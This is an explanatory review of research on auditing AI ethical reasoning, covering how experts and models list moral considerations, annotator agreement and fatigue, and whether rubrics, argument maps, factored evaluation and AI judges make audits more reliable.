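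The scenarios average 195 words and 23 criteria each, but the criteria count may overstate how many considerations such short cases contain, because the instructions required at least 20 criteria. Many of the criteria also aren't considerations in the sense of facts that count for or against an action. About 39%, or roughly nine per case, concern identifying considerations and assumptions. Another 24% concern how well the answer connects or trades off considerations, and the rest cover whether it is clear, helpful and harmless. For an auditor looking for omissions, nine is a better estimate than 23, though nine considerations still form 36 pairs.

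Experts leave out many of these points when they write an essay instead of a list. For 30 of the cases, other experts wrote analyses of about 500 words that they intended to be high quality. The analyses arguing for one conclusion scored 0.53 on average, and those arguing for the alternative scored 0.55, out of a possible 1. Depending on how one reads the scoring formula, they missed between a quarter and a half of the weighted criteria. Mistakes by the AI judge that scored them may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, an auditor should expect an essay-length justification to omit many points that an expert would list, and most of those omissions won't make the verdict wrong.

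### Did the philosophers miss anything?

In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, lists by three leading models of the time covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content, and AI lists had 2.26 times as many unmatched items as the philosophers' lists. These figures don't necessarily mean that experts overlook more than half of what matters in a moral case.

The difference looks smaller when averaged over the 11 models and 100 cases. A model's list for a case had about five items missing from the philosophers' list, and lacked about two that the philosophers included. The models also tended to write more. GPT-5.4 averaged about 36 items per case, compared with the philosophers' 23, and had the highest ratio of unmatched items, 4.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many items as the philosophers and had the lowest ratio, 1.63, so length explains much of the difference but apparently not all of it.

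The kind of item matters more. The table sorts the unmatched items by their main subject.

| Subject of the item | Only in the philosophers' lists | Only in the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations and limits of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |
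| Everything else | 385 | 912 |

The models' lead comes mostly from practical wisdom and framing. Common items in that group include connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, presenting the dilemma in a balanced way and suggesting practical steps. These improve an answer, but a philosopher who didn't list them hasn't overlooked a fact about the case. Without that group and the one on uncertainty, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.4. For consequences, duties and roles together, the models and the philosophers are almost level.

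Some of the extra items are real considerations, and a few look important. In a case about a music journalist who may write a tribute to a band after allegations against its singer, GPT-5.4 listed the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band as a possible source of bias, which the philosophers didn't. In a case about cooling the climate with aerosols, a model noted that the effects might be irreversible, which the philosophers also left out. The philosophers listed some points that the models didn't, such as the innocence of the other band members.

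AI models made all of these comparisons, which limits how much we can conclude from the numbers. GPT-5.4 helped decide which items had no match, although it had written some of the lists. Another model judged how much of the philosophers' content each AI list captured. It may have overestimated this, because it counted a match whenever an item made the same underlying point in any form. The measure probably doesn't track moral insight very well either, since LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, captured 86.2% of the content and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6%.

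An AI judge may also be unable to grade the importance of the unmatched items. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of clinical details without a written standard, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models that used a written standard had a kappa of 0.66. A panel of philosophers could grade a sample of the unmatched moral items without knowing who wrote them. This would be a much better test of whether experts miss things that matter.

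On current evidence, expert lists and AI lists both leave out some real considerations, so an auditor who compares an AI's reasoning with either kind will miss some omissions.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Most published dilemmas contain little besides the relevant details, because their writers have already removed the rest. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that this filtering does the hardest part of moral reasoning for the test-taker. A hospital file on the father and his daughter would also contain appointment times, blood pressure readings and insurance details.

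The researchers first used 12 published stories. Members of the public and six AI models answered questions about each one, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models beat the public at identifying the morally relevant features. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 586 new assessors and 12 new stories that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. This time three of the models did worse than the public and none did better. The largest gap was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answer assessors would prefer to the human one about 41% of the time. All six models are old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

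Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new stories, which is the more surprising result for auditing. The method may partly explain this. For each story, the researchers chose the best of several answers from the public and the best of three from philosophers, but used each model's first answer. Ordinary members of the public may therefore do worse than these results suggest. The assessors weren't philosophers either, and they could only compare two answers. If both answers left out a relevant fact, an assessor would notice only if they happened to think of it themselves. So the experiment measured which answers seemed more perceptive to other people, who may have missed the same considerations.

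Annotators also seem to miss moral content in the texts they label. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) reanalysed more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 annotators had given to tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. The labels recorded whether a text expressed any of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skorski and Landowska then had three AI models label the same texts.

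| | Moral content missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 52.7% | 10.1% |
| AI models | 19.4% | 16.1% |

The models had a lower threshold for reporting moral content, which explains only part of the difference. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.2 for the annotators and 1.9 for the models, so the models were also better at telling whether moral content was present.

These texts had no established correct labels, so Skorski and Landowska estimated them with a statistical model that gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. They included the AI model as one of the annotators. In the news collection, each extract had only about 1.3 human labels on average, so the AI supplied more than 40% of the labels used in the estimate, which could easily make it look more accurate than it was. An independent expert agreed with the AI on most of a selection of disputed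 texts, but some of the published examples are debatable. In one, a commenter asks whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", and Claude Sonnet 4 found care, fairness and authority where no human annotator had marked anything.

In every collection, people missed each value more than 40% of the time it was present. This includes the two collections labelled by trained annotators, where the AI had less influence on the estimated truth. The moral content was in the text they read, and they knew which five values to look for. An auditor searching for an omitted consideration has neither advantage and would probably miss more, but none of these experiments gave both tasks to the same people.

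## How reliable are annotators who weigh many factors at once?

Annotators who notice every consideration in a case can still disagree about the verdict. If weighing many considerations is difficult, agreement between annotators, measured by κ (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), should be lower on overall verdicts than on narrow questions about the same cases.

### Who benefits, and what to do

The most direct comparison is in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), from annotations collected to prepare a test of bias in AI models. Three annotators judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a close friend and colleague bullying students, and reporting it might end the friendship. The annotators chose between the two options (here, silence or reporting) from the dilemma alone, then chose again after reading a bad consequence of each. They also labelled the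 role or description of the person in question (here, the friend) as good, bad or neutral, and said which option was better for that person, regardless of what was right overall.

| Question | κ | Dilemmas without a unanimous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described? | 0.92 | 6 |
| Is the person's role good, bad or neutral? | 0.71 | 14 to 21 |
| What should be done, before reading the consequences? | 0.32 | 51 |
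| What should be done, after reading them? | 0.36 | 48 |

The last column is calculated from how often each pair of annotators agreed. They disagreed on about half of the dilemmas when they chose an action, but on only 6 when they said who would benefit. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because both questions had two possible answers and chance agreement is about 50% for each.

Annotators may disagree about what the teacher should do because the question is difficult. To judge whether silence is better for the friend, an annotator considers one person's interests. To decide what the teacher should do, she has to weigh those interests against the students' safety, the friendship and the teacher's own job, and she might answer differently next week. The disagreement might also come from values, since someone who puts loyalty first would defend silence every time. Both may have played a part,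 and κ can't distinguish differences in values from mistakes. Each annotator chose an action twice, but received new information in between, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

Reading the consequences hardly helped, which suggests that missing facts weren't the main cause of disagreement, though some annotators may simply have stuck to their first answer. The two questions also differ in more than breadth, since who benefits is mostly a factual matter and what to do is a moral one. A narrow moral question, such as how much the friendship should count, might divide people just as much as the verdict does.

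### Same verdict, different reasons

People don't always agree more on the narrower question. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 500 scenarios from an older collection called ETHICS. The annotators agreed on 88% of verdicts, with a κ of 0.755. That is about twice the κ for choosing an action in the 100 dilemmas, probably because the researchers had picked short, clear scenarios, fewer of which involved conflicts between strong considerations.

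The same annotators agreed much less about their reasons. When they judged an everyday action wrong, they picked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of principles that both people picked by the number that either picked. If one person picks harm and another picks harm and disrespect, the overlap is 0.5. The average was 0.42 for everyday actions and 0.27 for scenarios about excuses. Any principle that only one person picks lowers the score, and the score isn't corrected for chance, so it isn't comparable with κ. But annotators also chose one of four options as the main reason for each verdict on an excuse, and two people chose the same reason only 63% of the time. In one scenario, a driver says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators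 rejected the excuse, but only two classed it as irrelevant to the duty.

Annotators in Shafiei and colleagues' study agreed more on the narrow question than on the verdict, while Machidon and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason is that Shafiei and colleagues told annotators whose benefit to consider, whereas Machidon and colleagues left theirs to work out which principles were at stake.

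A study of literary taste fits this explanation. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) collected AI models' short justifications for preferring one passage to another. Two researchers independently read 98 pairs of these justifications and recorded which of six criteria each one used and whether the criterion counted for or against each passage.

| Criterion | κ on whether the explanation uses it | κ on its direction |
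|---|---|---|
| Following a formal rule | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Vocabulary and sound | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Fit with the genre | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Naturalness of the voice | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Originality | 0.27 | 0.96 |

The direction figures somewhat overstate agreement, because they leave out the doubtful explanations, counting only those in which both readers had found the criterion, and give partial credit for near misses. Still, this task resembles an audit more closely than most, because the researchers were reading an AI's stated reasons. Two auditors of the gene case would probably agree that a preventable harm counts in favour of telling the daughter, but they might well disagree about whether the AI had taken that harm into account or only mentioned it.

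Haverals and Martin point out that the lowest figures are partly due to how rarely the explanations used those criteria. A low κ can still reflect real disagreement about the rare cases. *BAIT* (2026) looks for wording in news articles that could trigger readers' cognitive biases. Its two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 articles about whether the text appealed to what is popular, but κ was only 0.23. One annotator marked three articles and the other four, so with five disagreements, they both marked only one article. An auditor looking for an unusual but decisive consideration, such as the father's misunderstanding, needs agreement on those rare cases.

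### Do more labels mean less agreement?

*What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of people labelling word meanings, intonation or speech sounds. Agreement fell as the number of available labels rose, with a standardised slope of −0.28 (0 would mean no relation), and the slope was similar in all three fields. One of the paper's tables swaps this slope with the one for the number of annotators, −0.09, but the sample sizes indicate that the text is correct.

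Agreement falls as the list of labels grows partly because annotators are less likely to match by chance. Two people who guess between two equally common labels agree half the time, but with ten such labels they agree a tenth of the time. Bayerl and Paul are confident that longer lists also make the task harder, because people have to remember more labels and draw finer distinctions, but they couldn't say how much of the fall each cause explains.

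This is indirect evidence about ethical audits, because labels are possible answers, not considerations. Someone identifying a speech sound chooses among perhaps twenty labels, while an auditor may weigh eight considerations to choose between only two options, approve or reject. The length of the annotators' guidelines might be a closer parallel, but it wasn't among the eight factors that Bayerl and Paul could test.

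Vague labels may reduce agreement between annotators more than a large number of labels does. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and reached an agreement of κ = 0.378. Merging the catch-all label with one that the annotators often confused with it raised κ only to 0.403. Counting only the 513 posts that both annotators had placed outside the catch-all raised it to 0.514, although dropping unclear posts would tend to raise agreement anyway. If this carries over to rubrics, a criterion like "raises other ethical concerns" could reduce agreement more than several extra precise criteria would.

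Trained annotators seem to agree with each other more often. In Bayerl and Paul's data, annotators agreed 70% of the time without training, 81% with training, and 86% with intensive training. These figures come from different projects, so the better-trained annotators may also have had clearer instructions or easier material.

### Tired annotators

Most experiments on auditing give each person a few cases, but paid annotators may judge thousands. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between them (κ) fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. As the work went on, two of them more often gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they had stopped thinking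 about each tweet.

The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but their speed didn't predict how well they agreed. They agreed more when they answered closer together in time. When all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, κ was 0.98, and when more than a day separated the first answer from the last, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines spread the later work over more days. But students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and comparing answers, even if the software hid their labels. If so, the early agreement is too high, and tiredness explains less of the decline.

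Tweet length barely affected agreement, with a κ of 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. This is mildly reassuring, but even the long tweets were short, and a longer tweet doesn't necessarily give the annotator more to weigh.

Moral labels are probably more tiring to assign than other labels. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), a study of social media posts about vaccination, five of nine annotators said it was very hard to identify a post's moral framing without help. They reported over 60% less exhaustion when an AI supplied suggested labels and explanations. This help may make the work less tiring, but an auditor who starts from an AI's explanation no longer gives an independent opinion, and two auditors who start from the same explanation may agree mainly because of it.

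### What a single preference leaves out

Developers often ask annotators for one overall preference between two AI responses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo compared overall scores for AI responses with separate reports of specific errors. The scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Annotators also reported fewer factual mistakes when a response sounded assertive.

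Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) take this approach much further in *JudgeProfile*, mostly with AI judges. They had 21 models choose between pairs of responses and compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity or level of detail. They then estimated from each model's choices how much weight it gave each attribute. One of Google's Gemma models gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Neither priority was stated, and a list of the model's overall choices wouldn't have revealed it.

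In a smaller part of the study, seven human raters agreed on 92.3% of comparisons of single attributes but on only 62.1% of overall choices. The researchers had chosen 21 of the 23 cases because AI models disagreed about which response was better, which partly explains the low overall figure. The result still suggests that people can see the same qualities in two responses and prefer different responses.

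Agreement on single attributes varied, at least among the AI judges. When two of them preferred different responses, they still agreed about 92% of the time on which was more harmful, but only 66% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 68% on which used the better strategy. A judge has to weigh several things to decide which strategy is better, even though it looks like a single attribute. A rubric can have the same weakness if it asks whether the AI "gave proper weight to confidentiality", because answering that question involves most of what makes the gene case difficult.

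### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Annotators can agree because they all rely on the same one or two striking factors. Suppose three auditors of the crowded gene case compare only the father's refusal (made-up weight 5) and the preventable harm (initial weight 3). All three approve the AI's advice not to tell the daughter, although telling her comes out ahead by 2 when all the weights are counted. If people simplify more as cases get longer, agreement could rise while accuracy falls. In the everyday scenarios of Machidon and colleagues, harm made up 41% of all the principles annotators mentioned. The annotators may have relied on the most obvious principle, or most of the scenarios may really have been about harm.

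Bayerl and Paul found clear evidence that agreement between annotators can be misleading. When people labelled intonation, groups of experts agreed 87% of the time, as did groups of novices, but mixed groups agreed only 78% of the time. Experts and novices looked equally reliable when measured separately, but they evidently heard some of the same speech differently.

Researchers can check accuracy more directly if they accept an expert's answers as the standard. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) did this for evaluative language in TED talks, using a senior linguist's labels. Annotators did worst on Judgement, the category for evaluations of people's character and behaviour, where they reached a score of 0.50 in only one subject area. Judgement is the category closest to moral assessment, but the scores measure only agreement with one expert.

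### Asking the same person twice

Repeating the cases would help to separate noise from real moral disagreement. Suppose that each annotator has a settled view of every dilemma, and that she occasionally slips and reports the opposite. Let *w* be how often a person repeats her own answer, *b* how often two people agree, and *q* the share of dilemmas on which their settled views match. Where their views match, two people agree as often as one person agrees with herself, which is *w*. Where their views are opposed, they agree only if exactly one of them slips, which happens with probability 1 − *w*. Therefore:

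b = q × w + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

q = (b + w − 1) / (2w − 1)

In Shafiei and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on 68% of actions after reading the consequences. The implications of this figure depend heavily on *w*, which nobody measured.

| How often a person repeats her own answer | Dilemmas on which settled views really differ |
|---|---|
| 95% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 5% |

The same 68% could therefore come from people with quite different values or from people who nearly all share the same values but often slip. The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every dilemma, but this is doubtful because hard dilemmas should produce more of them. Annotators who remember their first answer will also seem more settled than they are.

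Another way to test reliability is to estimate a person's weights from half of their judgements and check whether the other half gives the same weights. When Cao and colleagues did this with their AI judges, the two halves matched closely for every judge, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average, so the judges had stable but different priorities. Doing the same with people would require each person to judge many cases.

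Researchers could test the effect of extra considerations by giving annotators short and crowded versions of many cases and showing them each version twice. If annotators repeat their own answers less often in the crowded versions, the extra considerations are making the task harder. If they repeat themselves just as often but agree less with one another, the extra considerations are probably exposing differences in values. If neither rate changes, annotators may all be ignoring the additions. Researchers could check this by reversing a consideration that ought to matter, such as whether the father understood his test, and seeing whether any verdicts change.

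## Does splitting a case into separate questions help the auditor?

An auditor who can't relate eight considerations at once may still be able to answer eight questions one at a time. Decomposition means splitting a judgement into smaller judgements, making each one separately and combining them. People usually agree with one another more when they judge this way. There is much less evidence that they judge more accurately, and in one fairly large experiment they did worse.

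### Four ways to divide an audit

The most familiar aid is a weighted rubric, in which the auditor answers one criterion at a time and a fixed formula turns her answers into a score. This short rubric is for the crowded version of the gene case, filled in for an invented AI analysis that advises against telling the daughter.

| Does the analysis... | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| take the father's refusal into account? | 2 | yes |
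| ask whether he understood the test when he refused? | 3 | no |
| say how far early treatment lowers the risk? | 3 | yes |
| consider explaining the test to him and asking again? | 3 | no |
| mention the daughter's pregnancy? | 2 | yes |
| state the doctor's legal duty correctly? | 1 | yes |

The analysis scores 8 of 14 points, or 57%, so a hospital with a pass mark of 70% would send it back. The auditor didn't have to weigh the considerations herself, because the rubric's author had already done much of that by choosing the questions and their weights. If the author hadn't thought of the two questions about the father's understanding, the same analysis would have scored 8 out of 8.

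Rubrics often need several drafts. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) describes a method that splits broad criteria into finer ones and removes any that overlap or conflict. For instance, "Respects autonomy" might become one question about the father's control of his medical information and another about the daughter's choices.

The Mediating Assessments Protocol leaves the final weighing to people but delays it. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed it for business decisions such as whether to buy a competitor, and *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Lovallo et al.) sets out the steps. A committee first agrees on a few assessments that matter to the decision. For each one, somebody gathers the evidence and rates how strongly it supports or weighs against the proposal, leaving aside how important the topic is. The raters try not to influence one another or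 let their opinion on one topic affect the next. Unless a deal-breaker turns up, the committee discusses the case as a whole only after seeing all the ratings, and then it votes.

The hospital's ethics committee could rate the refusal, the preventable harm and the legal duty this way before anyone said whether the AI was right. Lovallo et al. advise against fixed weights, partly because the criteria may interact. Without fixed weights, the protocol suits the gene case better than a rubric would, but the committee could also weigh the ratings badly.

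An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top, the reasons for it underneath, and the evidence for each reason below that. For the AI's advice, the top box would read "the doctor should not tell the daughter". One box below it would say that the father refused, and another that he understood what he was refusing. When the auditor looked for evidence for the second reason, she would find that the clinic's notes contradict it. The map shows which reasons lack support, but it doesn't produce a score.

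The most extreme form of splitting gives each link in such a map to a different person, who doesn't see the rest. One person might judge only whether the notes show that the father understood the test. Another might assume all the reasons are true and judge whether they justify silence. AI safety researchers are interested in this because future AI systems may produce arguments too long for any one person to check.

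### Where the benefit could come from

Each separate question involves fewer factors, so the auditor is less likely to have to relate more than about four at once, which is her limit. The rubric splits the case on paper, much as people break a task into steps in their heads.

Separate answers may also protect the auditor from her first impression. Schweizer (2012), in *Comparing Holistic and Atomistic Evaluation of Evidence*, describes a theory that people make sense of a mass of conflicting evidence by discounting whatever doesn't fit. An auditor who already leans towards approving the AI's advice might treat the father's misunderstanding as a minor detail. That is harder to do if she first has to write down a separate answer about it.

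A fixed formula also combines the answers in the same way every time, whereas people weigh them differently from case to case. Robyn Dawes argued strongly for simple formulas in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). "Improper" means that nobody had calculated the best weights. In one of his comparisons, people's predictions of students' grades correlated at 0.33 with the real grades, while an equally weighted sum of the same cues reached 0.60. Dawes still thought people were needed to choose the cues and decide whether each one counts for or against.

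Kahneman found something similar in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted their later success poorly, so he had interviewers score six traits separately. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall impressions had. According to Lovallo et al., an intuitive prediction that interviewers made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. This is some of the better evidence for delaying an overall verdict instead of omitting it. But the army could later check how the recruits had turned out, which an ethics committee can't do for its verdicts.

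The last possible benefit is that errors partly cancel. Suppose an auditor makes *k* ratings on the same scale, each with a random error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance of kσ² from the errors themselves plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Averaging divides the sum by *k*, which divides its variance by k²:

variance of the average error = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

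The table shows the standard deviation of the average error, the square root of this variance, when σ is 1.

| Number of ratings | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

With independent errors, averaging ten ratings cuts the typical error by more than two-thirds. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, it cuts the typical error by only about 40%, and no number of further ratings could bring it below about 55% of a single rating's error. This is why the protocol is designed to keep the assessments separate. An auditor who likes the AI's conclusion may score everything a little too generously, and averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every rating equally. Unequal weights also reduce the benefit, because a total that depends mostly on one criterion is hardly more reliable than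 the answer to that criterion.

### People judging in parts

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals in parts, because nobody had compared split and whole ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) made that comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. People at conventions either gave a talk one overall rating or rated it on five criteria. Raters agreed with each other more under the split method in four of six sessions, significantly so in three. For posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Split ratings also varied less in 35 of 43 sessions, though averages of five numbers nearly always vary less than single numbers. These results don't show which method better identified good science.

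In later experiments reported in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), participants rated colleges or job applicants using four facts about each, and also chose between them in pairs. One experiment varied the number of options. Rankings based on separate ratings of each fact matched participants' own choices better than rankings based on overall ratings when there were 10 options, but not when there were 60.

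Participants preferred whole ratings in all three experiments. Arkes and colleagues suspected that a whole rating makes it easier to slip in criteria that shouldn't count, and in their third experiment, split ratings did generally separate the most relevant facts from the least relevant more sharply than whole ratings did. An auditor who finds the father unpleasant could let that affect an overall verdict without admitting it, but she would have more trouble fitting it into the rubric's six questions.

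Whether splitting helps seems to depend on what researchers measure. In *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, 115 workers rated their own jobs twice on 13 scales. Workers agreed more with one another when a formula combined their separate judgements than when they made a single overall judgement. But overall judgements matched the ratings of supervisors and job analysts just as well, and were just as stable between the two occasions. A doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), also found that whether splitting a judgement works better depends on the criterion of success.

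The largest gain in agreement comes from *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI-written summaries. Three annotators judged how faithful each of 120 summaries was to its source, either by giving the whole summary one rating or by marking each clause as faithful or not. Marking each clause reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 for summaries of short stories. For two sets of summaries of medical papers, it reduced the deviation from 11.8 to 7.3 and from 11.7 to 9.3. Both methods ranked the systems that wrote the summaries in the same order.

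Averaging many yes-or-no answers accounts for some of this drop. For the stories, the two methods also used different annotators. But the clause-by-clause scores gave more precise estimates of how well human judgement correlates with automatic measures, and narrowing the range of scores wouldn't do that by itself. So the clause-by-clause scores probably were less noisy.

Krishna and colleagues found that checking a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as checking all of them. An ethics auditor can't save time this way, because one overlooked consideration may reverse the verdict. Checking clauses also tests only what a summary contains, so it is closest to the auditor's point-by-point check.

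### Checking an AI's advice step by step

The experiment closest to an audit found no overall benefit from splitting. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people judged whether ten claims were true, with advice from an AI that was wrong about three of them. One claim was that a trade agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it. One group judged each claim as a whole. A second group saw the AI's answer to each part, a third had to work through the parts themselves before deciding, and a fourth also rated how useful each supporting document was.

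The table averages the published results for the seven claims where the AI was right and the three where it was wrong. In the last column, rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice counts as a false alarm.

| How people worked | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim | 86% | 34% | 0.7 |
| Saw the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 0.4 |
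| Worked through the steps | 80% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Worked through the steps and rated documents | 74% | 32% | 0.2 |

Working through the steps made people reject more good advice without helping them catch more bad advice overall. He et al. point out that the method can help when the AI is misleading. It raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on one misleading claim, but lowered it from 33% to 15% on another. Only three claims were misleading, so a different selection could easily change the average.

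The fourth group reported the highest mental load, which suggests that the extra questions used up attention people needed for the decision. Among those who worked through the steps, the half who handled them best reached the right verdict 70% of the time, and the other half 58%. People who judged whole claims averaged 71%, so even the better half did no better than them. Good fact-checkers would do well at both the steps and the final decision, so the gap between the two halves doesn't show that careful work on the steps improved the verdicts.

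### One judge for each step

The research organisation Ought ran the best-known test of one-step evaluation in 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a small argument map, or claim tree, to support the claim as well as possible. A second expert added quotations from the review that undermined it.

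The trees came in three depths. At depth 0, a judge saw only the claim, and at depth 1, the judge also saw short quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. A judge at this depth saw only one step and estimated either how likely a subclaim was given its quotations, or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Nobody saw the whole review, and at least four people judged each step.

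Ought collected 2,722 judgements and applied a weakest-link rule, which accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

A rule that rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The deeper trees did better than that. They rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half of the true ones, as expected under the weakest-link rule. If judges correctly pass each sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps has only a 66% chance of passing.

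The rise from 55% to 69% is a poor measure of whether splitting helps. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence at all, so most of the improvement came from showing people some quotations. Comparing depth 1 with depth 2 is a better test, and Ought could not show a significant difference between them. Ought also chose the pass marks after seeing the data. With three other pass marks, accuracy at depth 2 was 67%, 59% and 55%. No group read the whole review or the whole tree, so the experiment did not test whether judges who see everything would do better.

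Its most useful results concern what people couldn't judge without context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were adults, but no short quotation did. In another review, a descriptive paragraph was positive as a whole, although no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. Small steps evidently don't make omissions easy to see. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one choice of pass mark, and in eight of them judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

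Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and many saw several steps from the same tree, although the researchers tried to prevent this. Ought planned larger trees and better instructions. In a comment under Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the follow-up, but nobody answered.

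### Results from AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to score other models' answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a shift in this work from single scores to explicit criteria. The results are mixed. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both now old, with human raters. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters rank the answers in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

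When GPT-4o judged how well answers followed instructions, its agreement with people was 0.54 when it rated each answer as a whole, 0.46 when it answered each yes-or-no question in a separate request, and 0.17 when it answered all the questions together. In the last case it tended to say yes to everything, as a human auditor working through a checklist might. For student essays, splitting helped in some comparisons and hurt in others.

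The human ratings in the same study are more relevant to auditors. Three experts rated each answer as a whole and also answered the separate questions about it, and τ between the two kinds of score was only about 0.53. Splitting a case can evidently change the verdict even when the same people judge it. Part of the difference may come from the scoring formula, which counted every yes equally.

Other comparisons have mixed results. In *PRISM* (2026), a plain overall score from an AI judge beat two kinds of criterion-by-criterion scoring on all four tasks in one comparison. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists don't always improve AI judges' evaluations. But in *PrismaCoder* (2026), where people and three AI judges scored 100 samples of computer code, all three judges agreed with the people substantially more under a detailed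 rubric than under direct scoring. The people and the judges used the same rubric, though, so they would tend to agree even if it contained the wrong questions.

The judge's choice of what to split can matter more than whether it splits. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked AI judges whether a reference text fully supported each answer, and counted answers that omitted part of the reference as only partly supported. The table shows accuracy on one set of 400 answers, half of them incomplete.

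| Judge | Splits the answer into claims | Judges the whole | Splits the reference into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 72% | 93% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55% | 70% | 87% |

A judge who splits the answer can confirm every claim in it without noticing what is missing. Splitting the reference instead gives the judge a list of items to look for in the answer. AI judges of clinical notes improved for the same reason when they listed the transcript's facts first. Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the list of reference answers in half. Omissions of that kind are well suited to this method, so real ones would probably be harder to catch. Even so, it seems an ethics auditor should take her questions from the case file or an expert's list rather than from the AI's own reasons.

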